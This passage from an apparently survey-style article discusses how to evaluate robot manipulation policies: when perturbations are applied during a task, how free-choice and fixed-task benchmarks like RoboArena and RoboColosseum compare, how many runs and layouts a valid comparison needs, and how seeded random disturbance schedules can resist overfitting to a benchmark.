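Timing mattered for perceptual changes but had no detectable effect for physical ones. Perceptual changes, such as camera shifts, image noise, new lighting, new colours and extra objects, affect what the robot sees but not the task's geometry. They reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they arrived mid-motion than when they were there from the start (95 percent interval 4.3 to 6.4). Physical changes move the target or destination, block the path or disturb the robot itself. For these, the same difference was −0.6 points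 (−2.2 to 0.9), so arriving mid-motion could still have reduced performance by about 2 points more.

The gap between the two kinds of change was 6.0 points. It was positive for all ten policies but statistically significant for only four individually, so it describes the policies as a group and is weak evidence of which one handles timing best.

One recorded case shows how a late perceptual change can be easier to handle than an early one. A VLA called FLOWER had to turn off a light. In the Mid run, its gripper was already at the switch when the images became corrupted, and it turned the light off within 15 steps. In the Pre run, the images were corrupted from the start of the instruction, and the policy failed, with the light still on after 100 steps.

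To check that progress explains the benefit, Pakdamansavoji added a run that made a perceptual change mid-motion and then undid the robot's progress, moving the arm back to where it had been when the instruction began and rewinding the policy's memory to the same moment. Every policy did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse in this rewound run than in the Mid run. If lost progress were the only difference, the rewound run should also match the Pre run, and for three policies it did, within the 3-point margin set in advance. Most of the remaining shortfall came from the step limit, because the rewound run restarted with fewer steps left. When the Pre run had the same number of steps, the gap was below 2 points for every policy except one.

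Progress towards an object is less useful once the object has moved. After the target block moved, the gripper usually turned towards the new position within a few steps, in both failed and successful runs. Continuing to reach for the old position explains only a minority of failures, since the gripper passed through that position in 27 of the 150 failed runs.

A late perturbation clearly hurt performance only when it changed the instruction. Policies completed a new instruction 9.4 percentage points less often when it came mid-motion than when they had it from the start. This result comes from a small exploratory set of 30 planned cases per policy, some of which never took place.

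### Early, late and temporary changes

The Mid run normally makes its change just before the grasp. In an exploratory test of three policies, Pakdamansavoji also started image noise at six moments, with 100 cases for each. The policies lost 6 to 15 points when the noise began with the instruction, 4 to 10 when it began just before the grasp, and at most 3 when it began after the robot had touched the object. But when the target moved, FLOWER lost 6 to 9 points at each of the four moments tested. The figures show the effect of timing only roughly, because the mix of tasks differed between moments and noise that starts later affects fewer steps. Still, they suggest that a test that disturbs the camera only after contact will miss most of the harm.

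A perturbation can also end before the run does. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another simulated benchmark, fixes the phase in which each event starts and how long it lasts. Some of its events interrupt a camera or a control signal and then restore it, although restoring the signal doesn't undo what happened to the scene during the interruption. In Pakdamansavoji's tests, X-VLA lost 30.2 points when a block moved and stayed in its new position, and 11.6 when the block returned after 10 steps. Those figures come from 43 cases and have wide intervals. But dragging a cup away and putting it back is a different test from leaving it in its new place, even if both start at the same moment.

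Lasting changes can also affect later instructions. When a policy completed the affected instruction in both Base and Mid, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one after a change. The timing of the change made little difference to success on that next instruction. Where all three runs completed the affected instruction, success on the next one was 85.5 percent in Base, 78.0 percent in Pre and 77.5 percent in Mid. Tests on a chain of tasks should therefore continue after a recovery to capture this loss.

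### Choosing the moment without looking at the outcome

In CALVIN-MAX, the software finds the step that meets the 6 cm trigger in the Base run and makes the change at the same step in the Mid run. It does this partly out of necessity, because the Pre run has to make the change before the policy starts the instruction, so the software must determine beforehand where the block would be at the trigger and where it should end up.

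The software never uses the outcome of the Base run to choose when to make the change. If it made changes only in cases where the policy had succeeded, the measured effect could only be zero or negative, because a failure could never turn into a success. The test would have missed the 264 LIBERO-MAX cases in which MolmoAct2 succeeded only with the change.

On a physical robot, selecting on the outcome would distort the result even more, because the second run doesn't repeat the first exactly. Suppose a policy succeeds 70 percent of the time, and chance decides which runs fail. A tester repeats only the layouts on which the first run succeeded, this time with a harmless disturbance. About 70 percent of the repeats will succeed, so the disturbance will seem to have lowered the success rate by 30 points, though it had no effect.

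Even with such a trigger, the planned change often doesn't happen. Across the ten policies and the eight shared kinds of change, the cases divided as follows:

| What happened to the planned change | Perceptual | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| The software made it | 73.6 percent | 52.1 percent |
| The policy had already failed an earlier instruction | 19.8 percent | 20.1 percent |
| The run never met the trigger condition | 6.0 percent | 7.6 percent |
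| No valid change existed, or it failed a check | 0.5 percent | 20.3 percent |

Pakdamansavoji gives a case its Base outcome if the change did not happen, so that case adds zero to every difference. This prevents a policy from improving its score by failing early, but it can make a severe change look mild. For example, moving the target 6 cm led to an average loss of 13.4 points, while moving it 12 cm led to a loss of 10.6. The software could carry out 66 percent of the shorter moves and only 36 percent of the longer ones. Dividing each loss by the share of moves carried out gives about 20 points per completed short move and 29 per completed long one, which reverses the order.

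The same problem would distort a comparison of perceptual and physical changes, because the software carried out far fewer of the physical ones. The timing effects for the two groups therefore use only cases where the change took place. Pre and Mid cover the same cases, so comparing them is fair for each policy. But the physical changes that passed the checks may be easier than those that didn't.

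### When a person or a clock chooses the moment

A tester who improvises usually waits for a good moment to interfere. For example, the tester might wait until the robot has a firm hold on a cup and then partly cover the camera. Like the judge in *Pay attention!*, this tester disturbs only runs that are going well, which inflates the success rate. The disturbance also comes late, when losing part of the view may matter least, so the success rate reflects both the choice of runs and the timing.

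Tossing a coin to decide which promising runs to disturb would remove the effect of the tester's choice, but it wouldn't show what would have happened if the tester had covered the camera during the reach. To learn that, the tester would have to disturb some runs earlier, following a rule that doesn't depend on how well the robot seems to be doing.

Perturbing at a fixed time doesn't depend on the tester's judgement, but it affects fast and slow policies at different stages, as happened with π0 and GR00T N1.7 on the pushing task. In CALVIN-MAX, the moment just before the grasp came a median of 28 steps into the instruction for OpenVLA-OFT and 66 steps for 3D Diffuser Actor. If image noise began at step 45 for both, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate would probably fall less because it would be further along in the task.

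An event trigger can put two systems at the same stage and still give them different events. *ActOR* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a humanoid that clears used bottles from a simulated operating room. A language model plans the task as a series of ready-made skills, such as walking to an object and picking it up. After each skill, the full system tells the planner what happened, so the planner can try again or change the plan. The comparison version stops as soon as a skill reports a failure.

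Each disturbed trial had one of three perturbations: the simulator moved a bottle at least 0.5 m when the robot first set off towards it, the robot stopped 1 to 2 m short on its first walk to an object, or its first grasp was off by 5 to 8 cm. Both versions received the same type of perturbation and the same random seed in each trial, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues point out that the event can still differ, because it depends on which object the robot approaches first. If one version starts with the saline and the other with the alcohol, the same rule moves different bottles. A version that stops before its first grasp is never given the grasping error.

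The full system succeeded in 31 of 60 disturbed trials and the comparison version in 5 of 60, a gap too wide for such differences to explain. With a narrower gap, a reader would need to know which bottle moved in each trial, from where and to where. It would help to name the bottle in advance. For example, the rule could be to move the saline when the robot first heads for it, whether the robot goes for it first or second. Both versions would then face the same event, though it might come at different times. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also moved the bin or added a bottle during exploratory runs on a physical humanoid. They report that the robot replanned in successful runs but give no success rate for these tests.

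A laboratory could adapt the three-run design to a physical arm, although Pakdamansavoji leaves real robots to future work. For a task with a single instruction, the Pre run starts with the cup in its new position. In the Mid run, a slider carries the cup to the same position when the gripper comes near. The arm can't replay its earlier motion exactly, so the laboratory couldn't match the three kinds of run case by case. It would instead choose the kind at random before each run and compare the averages.

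The main obstacle to detecting an effect of timing is the number of runs required. If the true success rates were 78 percent in Pre and 84 percent in Mid, as in the example above, the laboratory would need about 670 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes per run, that is about 45 hours. Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. On CALVIN-MAX, X-VLA succeeded in 49.4 percent of runs when the camera shifted before the instruction and 63.8 percent when it shifted mid-motion. About 180 runs of each kind, or 12 hours of testing, would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size.

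## Do free-choice tests and fixed tests rank robot policies alike?

Hundreds of runs are easier to collect when many laboratories share the work. Two projects have done this with physical robots by letting each tester choose the task and the scene, and both compared the resulting ranking of policies with one from a fixed list of tasks. They provide the largest body of physical evidence comparing free-choice and fixed tests, but their testers do not interfere once a run has started. The results would apply to disturbances only if the reason free choice worked still holds when someone moves a cup while the robot is reaching for it.

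### Seven universities, any task

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) recruited evaluators at seven universities who all use the same kind of robot, a Franka arm on a mobile table. For each comparison, a central server picks two of seven policies at random and hides their identities. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction such as "Put the tape in the drawer", and runs both policies back to back, restoring the scene as closely as possible in between. The evaluator then scores each run's progress from 0 to 100 and states which policy did better. The project collected 612 comparisons.

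Evaluators decide for themselves what "better" means. In 11 percent of the comparisons, their preference did not match their progress scores. In one case, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one arm went straight to it and the other turned to some plastic food halfway through.

A common way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

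P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A policy whose ability is 1 higher than its rival's should win 73 percent of their comparisons. The fitted abilities put all policies on one scale, so even policies that were never compared directly can be ranked against each other. But the model assumes that every comparison took place under the same conditions. If a task is so hard that both policies fail, the evaluator's preference reveals little about which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore also fitted a version that sorts comparisons into 60 unobserved groups by difficulty and lets each policy be stronger in some groups than in others.

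To check the rankings, Atreya and colleagues had the evaluator run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and score their progress. This made 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts, and the average progress scores gave the reference ranking. They then compared it with the rankings from free choice and from a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy.

| Ranking | Correlation with the reference | Rank error, in points of progress |
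|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | 0.69 | 13 |
| Free choice, Elo ratings (updated after each comparison, as in chess) | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| Free choice, Bradley–Terry | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Free choice, Bradley–Terry with task difficulty | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Free choice, average progress in the compared runs | 0.98 | 1.1 |

Each policy's error is the largest difference in reference score between it and any policy that the test ranked in the wrong order relative to it. The rank error is the average of these errors over the seven policies.

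The free-choice ranking agreed with the reference much better than the fixed test did, and not only because it used more runs. Atreya and colleagues report that about 100 comparisons, or 200 rollouts, already gave a good ranking, while the fixed test used 308 rollouts. However, the reference is not neutral, because it comes from the same freely chosen scenes and shares two of its seven rollouts per scene with the free-choice ranking. The result shows that a narrow list of tasks is a poor predictor of performance on a broad mixture, but not that these evaluators chose the right mixture.

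The correlations also overstate how well the tests agree, because one of the seven policies is far worse than the rest. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) lists average progress scores for seven RoboArena policies. Six score between 0.35 and 0.46, and the seventh, which divides each movement into coarse bins, scores 0.05. A test that reversed the order of the best five would still have a correlation of 0.97 with these scores, as long as it scored the binning policy far below the others.

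With these scores, reversing the order of all six better policies would give a rank error of only about 7 points. If the reference scores were similar, the fixed test's error of 13 means that it placed the binning policy above at least one clearly better one. So the free-choice test separated good policies from bad ones where the fixed test did not, but the high correlations are weak evidence that it ordered the good ones correctly.

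### How much of a ranking is real

Badithela and colleagues reanalysed RoboArena data with AnyRank, a method that leaves two policies unranked until the evidence separates them. The simplest way to keep the chance of any wrong ordering below 10 percent is to divide that risk equally among the 21 pairs that seven policies form. Each pair then gets about 0.5 percent, which requires a lot of evidence for every pair. AnyRank also starts by dividing up the risk, but once it has ranked a pair, it passes that pair's share on to the undecided ones. It tends to choose the next run from the pairs with the largest shares. The 10 percent limit holds even if the tester checks the results after every run and stops at any point. AnyRank needed up to half as many physical runs as the equal-shares approach.

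Even with 5,106 rollouts, it could not rank the best five policies against one another. It found only that all five were better than π0, and that π0 was better than the binning policy. A Bradley–Terry model always produces a complete order, however little evidence there is. The version behind RoboArena's public leaderboard changed its order of the five between 2,450 and 5,106 rollouts, swapping two pairs of neighbours.

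Badithela and colleagues rank policies by progress scores and treat some Bradley–Terry orderings as errors. Some of the disagreement may instead arise because Bradley–Terry uses preferences, and an evaluator may prefer a policy that makes slightly less progress but moves more decisively.

For perturbation tests, the number of rollouts needed matters more. More than 700 rollouts per policy were not enough to rank the best five policies, which differ by less than 6 points of average progress. A test that adds improvised disturbances will have at least as much variation to average out.

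### Free choice beside twenty fixed tasks

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran both free-choice and fixed tests on a larger scale. In the free-choice part, the Open Track, a tester invents a task from whatever is at hand and runs two anonymous policies on it, one after the other, with the same robot, instruction, objects and time limit. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the project collected 5,699 comparisons, each on a different task, at 124 sites including offices, homes, food courts and factories. It compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models that control the robot one movement at a time.

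Nguyen and colleagues rank the contestants with a formula that the statistician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960 for school-style tests. The probability that policy p succeeds on task t is

q = σ(θ_p − β_t),

where θ_p is the policy's ability and β_t is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the policy succeeds half the time. If the task is 2 units harder, it succeeds 12 percent of the time.

Each task appears in only one comparison, and its two results are too few to estimate its difficulty. The model therefore starts from the tester's rating of the task, from 1 to 10. It estimates a typical difficulty for each rating, which always increases with the rating, and a task's two results can then shift its difficulty away from the typical value. The model estimates the policies' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

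If both policies fail a task that the tester rated 2 for difficulty, the model raises its estimate of the task's difficulty and lowers its estimates of both policies' abilities. If they fail a task rated 9, the ability estimates barely change, because the model already predicted failure. A double failure doesn't show which of the two is better, but it does affect how both compare with the other six policies. The ranking therefore depends on the testers' ratings. If testers rate a task after watching both policies fail, they may call it harder than they would have beforehand, and the model will then lower both ability estimates too little.

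Both policies often fail in the same comparison. Policies succeeded in 30.7 percent of runs on tasks rated 1 to 4 and in 0.4 percent on tasks rated 9 or 10. If every policy succeeded 10 percent of the time, both would fail in 81 percent of comparisons. Exactly one would succeed in 18 percent, so only about 1,000 of the 5,699 comparisons would directly favour one policy over the other.

This helps to explain why the ranking takes so long to settle. Random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons ordered an average of 90 percent of policy pairs the same way as the full data did, and reaching 95 percent took about 4,800. When Nguyen and colleagues directed comparisons to the most uncertain pairs, 400 to 500 were enough for 90 percent. These figures measure stability, because they compare each subset with the project's own final ranking, which any growing subset must eventually match.

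The fixed part of the project, the Fine-tune Track, has 20 tasks, five for each of four robots. A card for each task specifies the objects, setup, time limit, success criteria and steps that count as partial progress. Only the five VLAs took part. For each task, every VLA trained on the same 100 demonstrations and then made 25 attempts.

### Two kinds of disagreement

The policy rankings in the Fine-tune Track differed from robot to robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between them with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every policy has the same average rank. They found 0.24 across the four robots. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the policies' order on one robot barely predicted their order on another.

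This figure comes entirely from the fixed tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of free choice. It doesn't isolate the effect of the robot either, because the robots had different tasks. Part of the disagreement comes from the G1 humanoid, on which no policy completed any task and average progress ranged only from 13 to 23 percent. Without the G1, W rises to 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings.

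The comparison covers the three robots used in both the free-choice and fixed-task tracks: the inexpensive SO-101 arm, the Franka arm, and a pair of YAM arms. Five policies make ten pairs per robot, and each pair can rank in the same order or a different order on the two tracks.

| Robot | Rank correlation between the tracks | Pairs in the same order | Agreement between two halves of the Open Track sites |
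|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | −0.20 | 4 of 10 | 59 percent |
| Franka | −0.40 | 3 of 10 | about 85 percent |
| Two YAM arms | 0.20 | 6 of 10 | about 85 percent |

In total, 13 of the 30 pairs kept their order, about as many as expected by chance. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first in the Fine-tune Track, while G0.5 ranked second in the Open Track and last in the Fine-tune Track.

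The tracks differ in too many other ways for this to prove that free-choice and fixed tests disagree. Most importantly, they tested different policies. In the Open Track, π0.5 had trained on a large, general dataset for each robot. In the Fine-tune Track, it started again from its base version and trained only on the 100 demonstrations. The two networks share a name and an architecture, but the second had trained on the exact task in the place where the test was held. A policy that learns well from 100 examples can still do poorly on an unfamiliar task in someone's kitchen.

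The tracks also rank by different measures, the Open Track by success and the Fine-tune Track by average progress. Chance affects the SO-101 ranking as well. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the Open Track sites into two halves and ranked all the contestants separately on each. On that arm, the halves agreed on the order of only 59 percent of pairs of contestants, so its free-choice ranking was unlikely to agree closely with any other. The halves agreed much better on the other two robots, so chance is a weaker explanation for the reversals there.

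The ranking also depends on which tasks are chosen. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but failed all 25 attempts to put a marker in a holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but placed the marker 22 times. LingBot-VLA v2 ranked third over the five tasks, and would have ranked second without the marker task and last without the drawer task. Because 25 attempts measure performance on a task fairly precisely, another laboratory with the same robot, trained policies and task cards would probably get a similar ranking, though one that picked five other tasks might not.

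To isolate the effect of free choice, a laboratory would have to run the same trained policies on both fixed and freely chosen tasks and score them the same way. Of the two projects, RoboArena comes closer, because its policies were not retrained for the fixed test. But its fixed tasks differ from the free ones in variety as well as in who chose them, and the greater variety may well explain most of the advantage.

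### Why unmatched sites can still be compared

Neither project tries to make one site resemble another. Suppose policy A succeeds in 80 percent of runs in a laboratory and 40 percent in a kitchen, while policy B succeeds in 60 and 20 percent. If one team tests A in the kitchen and another tests B in the laboratory, B looks better by 20 points. If each team tests both policies at its own site, both find that A is better by 20 points, because the kitchen lowers both policies' success rates by the same amount.

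The scene therefore has to stay the same only for the few minutes that a pair of runs takes. Keeping lighting, cameras and furniture constant for months is much harder, and even a single laboratory may fail to do it. The shirt-folding policy, for example, stopped working after a reorganisation.

Matching within the pair removes only what affects both policies equally. A tester who favors drawer tasks would rank LingBot-VLA v2 above MolmoAct2, a tester who favors marker tasks would rank them the other way, and both would be right about their own tasks. The overall ranking depends on the mix of tasks, which in a free-choice test depends on the testers' habits. Having many testers helps because no one person's habits dominate.

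RoboColosseum employs at most 30 full-time operators across its 124 sites. If the same operators worked at sites in both halves of the split, the check would not detect their shared habits.

Atreya and colleagues mention two further limits. The design makes it hard to change one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, and they have not tested what happens if an evaluator deliberately tries to distort the results. Most perturbation tests are meant to change one thing at a time. A ranking from freely chosen disturbances might show which policy copes better overall, but not whether late moves or hard pushes caused the difference.

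### Can a tester disturb both policies in the same way?

Under the same principle, the tester could disturb the robot in any way, provided that both policies in a pair receive the same disturbance. The simplest way to ensure this is to choose the disturbance before either run. The tester might write down "when the gripper touches the cup, slide the cup a hand's width towards the plate", run both policies under that rule, and invent a different disturbance for the next pair. The disturbances would then vary across pairs as much as the testers' ideas do, even though each pair is scripted.

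*RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for tasks in a simulated world of coloured blocks. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model turns this into a program that fixes the objects, the range of starting positions and the test for success. Every policy can then attempt the same task. Wang and colleagues found that the variety of one person's tasks soon levelled off, while pooling tasks from more people kept adding new ones. They also point out that two programs can fit the same description but differ in their tolerances or in when they check for success. A phrase like "a hand's width" is similarly open to interpretation, although this matters less if one tester handles both runs.

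A tester who writes the disturbance down first loses much of the benefit of improvising, because they can no longer respond to what the robot seems about to do. Alternatively, the tester can improvise against the first policy and repeat the same action against the second. People can't repeat a push exactly by hand, as the balance tests showed. Replaying a recorded jolt through the robot's own motors comes close, and Zhang and colleagues do this on their xArm6. But even a perfect copy may not be the same test for the second policy, because the original disturbance was partly a response to the first policy's behaviour.

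Repeating a perturbation at the same time in each run catches fast and slow policies at different stages of the task. The difference can be extreme in RoboColosseum, where some comparisons are between a VLA and a general-purpose AI model that must wait for a reply over the internet before each movement. When the VLA's gripper is about to close, the AI model may not have moved the arm at all, so moving the cup gives it little more than a different starting layout. In the existing comparisons, the scene doesn't change by itself, so a slow policy loses time but still faces the same problem.

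Smaller delays could matter too. RoboArena runs its policies on remote servers. Atreya and colleagues found the added delay negligible for the stationary tasks they usually test, but they expect that more dynamic tasks may need a computer beside the robot. Moving the cup during the reach makes the task more dynamic, so a policy with a slower connection might fail for reasons unrelated to its training.

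The tester could line up the two runs by waiting to perturb each one until the gripper is about to close. But the second policy may never get that far, and dropping the pair would then remove one of its failures from the results.

A tester can also tailor a disturbance to whichever policy is tested first. Suppose two policies are equally good. In any given scene, each fails if the cup moves one way, left or right, and succeeds if it moves the other way. The two policies' weak directions are unrelated. A tester watches policy A for a few seconds, guesses its weak direction, and moves the cup that way. The guess is right 80 percent of the time, so A fails in 80 percent of runs. The tester then makes the same move against policy B. It matches B's weak direction only half the time, so B fails in 50 percent of runs and appears 30 points better because it was tested second.

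Randomising the order fixes the problem in this example. Each policy goes first in half the pairs and fails in 65 percent of its runs overall. The difference between first and second runs, 80 against 50 percent, shows how much the testers exploited what they saw. But the 65 percent is an average of the two, so it isn't the failure rate under a tester who aims or under one who doesn't.

Randomising the order of the policies does not remove the advantage a tester gains when one policy is more predictable. If policy A hesitates visibly before each grasp and policy B gives no such cue, the tester can time a disturbance to A's grasp but can only guess with B. A might then fail in 65 percent of runs and B in 50. That gap reflects a real weakness in A if people may deliberately obstruct the robot, but it makes A look worse than it is if people will only bump into the robot by accident.

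Another way to avoid aiming at either policy is to start both from the same disturbed situation. *RoboRecover* (2026), a simulated benchmark, replays recorded actions that lead to an awkward state, such as a half-completed grasp, and then hands control to the policy under test. Small differences in the replay can lead to a different state, so the software compares the replayed state with the original, and 97 percent of replays passed. Four policies tried each candidate state five times, and the benchmark kept only states with 2 to 18 successes in the 20 attempts. This removes states too easy or too hard to separate policies, although other policies might have found them harder or easier.

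A tester could move a physical robot's arm to recorded joint angles and place the objects on marks to approximate a state that another policy reached. This would work for a scene at rest but not for a cup that is still sliding. Unlike a live disturbance, it would also give no credit to a policy that rarely reaches that state, perhaps because it approaches cups slowly and from above.

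## Can perturbations be drawn at random and still be repeated in another laboratory?

Publishing a schedule of disturbances lets other laboratories repeat a test, but it also lets developers train a policy on exactly those disturbances. Drawing the disturbances at random makes such training harder, but another laboratory must still be able to rebuild each case. Gläßer and colleagues make random starting scenes repeatable by having a program generate each one from a seed. Extending their method to disturbances during the run, such as moving a cup, requires several more decisions, and the method is less efficient when a person moves the cup.

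### Training for the test

Most evidence that policies can fit a known test comes from simulation, and from changes made before the robot starts. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 10,030 variations of simulated tasks, changing the camera, the lighting, the robot's starting pose and other conditions. They also generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under such changes. Training on these raised one VLA's overall success rate from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. With a changed camera, it rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent.

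*VLA-Retain* (2026) trains a VLA on camera changes alone. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.2 to 94.5 percent, while success with a changed starting pose stayed at about 25 percent and success with rearranged objects fell from 70.8 to 67.9 percent. The policy became better at handling moved cameras, but its camera score does not show that it copes well with disturbances in general.

Training on some disturbances sometimes makes a policy more robust to others. The training method in *RobustVLA* (2025) also made a policy more robust to disturbances it had not met in training, such as external forces. In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), training on the single changes from LIBERO-Plus improved π0.5's score on combinations of changes by 10.9 points, compared with 31.8 for training on data built around the policy's diagnosed weaknesses. A reader therefore needs to know which policies trained on the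 test's disturbances. *Libra-VLA* (2026) lists those policies separately from the rest. Training on the LIBERO-Plus demonstrations raised its own model's average from 79.5 to 82.3 percent but lowered its success with a changed starting pose from 48.8 to 41.8 percent.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, audited five popular simulated benchmarks. On one of them, LIBERO, they tested a deliberately limited model with 90 million parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. The model could not read instructions, but LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list, so it looked up each task by its number. It came within one point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

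A policy could learn a similar shortcut from a fixed disturbance. If the cup always moves when the gripper is 6 cm away, the policy could learn to pause there and look again. It would then pass the test even if it couldn't notice a cup that moved at any other moment.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overfitting, in which a policy fits a test more closely than the ability the test is supposed to measure. The policy can fit the particular test cases (sample overfitting) or the narrow range from which they are drawn (distribution overfitting). They found little sample overfitting. New starting positions from LIBERO's own generator changed three policies' success rates by less than a percentage point. On CALVIN, new sequences from the official generator changed the average number of completed instructions, out of five, by at most 0.11.

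CALVIN's official test always starts the blocks in the same positions, though in training they can start anywhere within a range. When Jiang and colleagues redrew the positions from that range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed instructions to 3.14, and two other policies lost 0.75 and 0.50. But new random cases are of little use if the range is too narrow. A schedule that always moves the cup 10 cm, in a new random direction each time, could still favour a policy that copes with 10 cm and fails at 4 cm.

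Developers can fit a policy to a test without training on it by keeping whichever version scores best. In the audit, choosing the best of several saved versions raised the small model's LIBERO average from 95.1 to 97.6 percent. The same risk exists on physical robots. *CLIFT* describes testing each successive version of a policy from the same starting layouts, which makes the versions easy to compare but lets developers see results on the same test repeatedly.

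### Publishing the range and hiding the cases

Gläßer and colleagues propose standardising the distribution of cases instead of the cases themselves. Everyone knows the program that generates the scenes, but not which scenes it will produce. The program's seed identifies each scene, so a second laboratory can rebuild the scene afterwards.

One benchmark uses the IKEA KALLAX shelf because laboratories almost anywhere can buy one. In the experiments, a program left six of the shelf's twelve compartments empty and filled the others from a pool of up to 82 inserts, such as doors and drawers. A website turns each random seed into assembly instructions. The full pool allows more than 200 trillion layouts, so training on the exact test layouts is infeasible. However, a developer could still buy the shelf and every insert, and train a robot that opens these doors perfectly but fails on an ordinary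 kitchen cupboard.

Gläßer and colleagues tested the idea in Germany and Switzerland with two robots that have arms, the four-legged Spot and the wheeled Stretch 3. Each had to open doors and drawers by at least 10 cm. The robots ran related but different software and made 568 attempts in total.

| Robot and task | Layouts | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, doors | 6 | 62 | 71 percent |
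| Stretch, doors | 7 | 130 | 18 percent |
| Spot, drawers | 6 | 88 | 88 percent |
| Stretch, drawers | 8 | 288 | 64 percent |

Spot was clearly better at both tasks, but small samples could hide this. On three random subsets of layouts, Spot's success rate with drawers was 65.0, 100 and 87.5 percent, while Stretch's was 61.9, 51.3 and 70.7 percent. If one laboratory had tested Spot on its first subset and another had tested Stretch on its third, Stretch would have appeared almost 6 percentage points better. Random cases protect against training for the test, but the results then depend partly on which cases are drawn, so the laboratories need enough cases to average out the differences.

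### How many cases a comparison needs

For two robots that each face K layouts, Gläßer and colleagues give the variance of the measured difference in success rate as

Var = 2[(1 − p)σ² + B/J] / K.

- σ² measures how much the layouts differ in difficulty. It is the variance, from layout to layout, of a robot's true success rate.
- J is the number of attempts at each task in a layout.
- B measures the chance variation within a layout when the robot tries each task once. If a layout has M tasks and the robot succeeds at task i with probability qᵢ, its contribution is the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) divided by M², and B is the average over layouts.
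- p is the share of layouts that both robots face.

The factor of 2 appears because both robots' results vary. Adding layouts reduces every term, but adding attempts per layout reduces only the B term. Testing both robots on the same layouts removes the σ² term, because a difficult layout lowers both robots' scores and cancels out of the difference.

To detect a true gap of δ, each robot needs at least

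K = 2z²[(1 − p)σ² + B/J] / δ²

layouts. Gläßer and colleagues use z = 2.49, which accepts a 10 percent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real one.

Suppose σ² is 0.04, so the success rate typically varies by 20 points from layout to layout. Suppose also that B/J is 0.02, roughly the value for a robot that opens each of four doors half the time and tries each door three times. Each robot then needs 19 layouts to detect a gap of 20 points if the robots share no layouts, 13 if they share half and 7 if they share all of them.

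Extra attempts are a poor substitute for extra layouts. If the robots share no layouts, raising the attempts per door from three to six would reduce the layouts each robot needs from 19 to 16, but increase its total attempts from 228 to 384. Even with unlimited attempts, each robot would need 13 layouts. Extra attempts make sense mainly when rebuilding the shelf takes much longer than trying a door again.

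In the shelf experiment, Gläßer and colleagues calculate that sharing half of the layouts reduces the smallest detectable gap from 33.3 to 25.6 points for doors and from 23.2 to 18.3 points for drawers. The observed gap was 53.1 points for doors, far above both thresholds, and 24.4 points for drawers, just above the threshold for unshared layouts. The variances used in these calculations come from six to eight layouts per robot, so the gains are uncertain.

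The formula also assumes that a layout is equally hard for both robots, which is doubtful when one has legs and the other has wheels. If the layouts' effects on the two robots have correlation r, the term (1 − p)σ² becomes (1 − rp)σ². With r = 0.5, the example needs 13 fully shared layouts instead of 7. A negative correlation would make sharing layouts counterproductive. In RoboColosseum, for example, the drawer and marker tasks favoured opposite policies.

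A single researcher rebuilt the shared layouts in both laboratories, so the experiment doesn't show how closely two teams would match if each followed the instructions on its own. Operators make mistakes even within one project. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a physical benchmark on inexpensive arms, excluded two runs after operators had reset the scene incorrectly. Its operators also placed objects at random within set ranges but did not record the positions, so nobody can rebuild those scenes. A seed avoids this loss because the positions are on record before the operator places anything.

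The seed also fixes only the starting scene, with no interference during the run.

### A seeded schedule of disturbances

The same method can generate disturbances. For a robot that has to put a cup on a plate, a published program could draw the type, phase, direction and distance of a disturbance for each run. Four cases from one seed might look like this:

| Case | Type | Phase | Direction | Distance |
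|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slide the cup | Late in the reach | Away from the robot | 4 cm |
| 2 | Slide the plate | While carrying the cup | Left | 11 cm |
| 3 | None | Early in the reach | None | None |
| 4 | Slide the cup | Early in the reach | Right | 8 cm |

In case 3, the tester's hand enters and leaves without touching anything. Without such cases, a policy could learn that a hand in the image always means something is about to move. These cases also provide undisturbed runs under the same conditions as the disturbed ones.

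A second laboratory may get a different table if the program draws all the cases in one long sequence, because having to redraw case 2 could change every later case. Giving each case its own seed, such as the schedule's seed combined with the case number, prevents this. Zhang and colleagues do something similar for the policy's own randomness in the simulations for their CoRe recovery method, setting its seed to one million plus the scene number.

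Some draws will be impossible, such as an 11 cm slide for a plate 6 cm from the edge of the table. The program should reject these before the run, using only the starting scene and a written rule. Rejecting them during the run would let the policy's behaviour influence which cases it faced.

With few runs, independent draws can also give laboratories different mixtures of disturbances by chance. In 20 runs, one laboratory might draw late disturbances 11 times and another 5 times. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies statistically, discusses sampling without replacement, so that every policy faces each type of condition equally often. A schedule could do the same by fixing the number of early, late and carrying-phase cases and randomising only their order. The variance formula, which assumes independent draws, would then slightly overstate the uncertainty.

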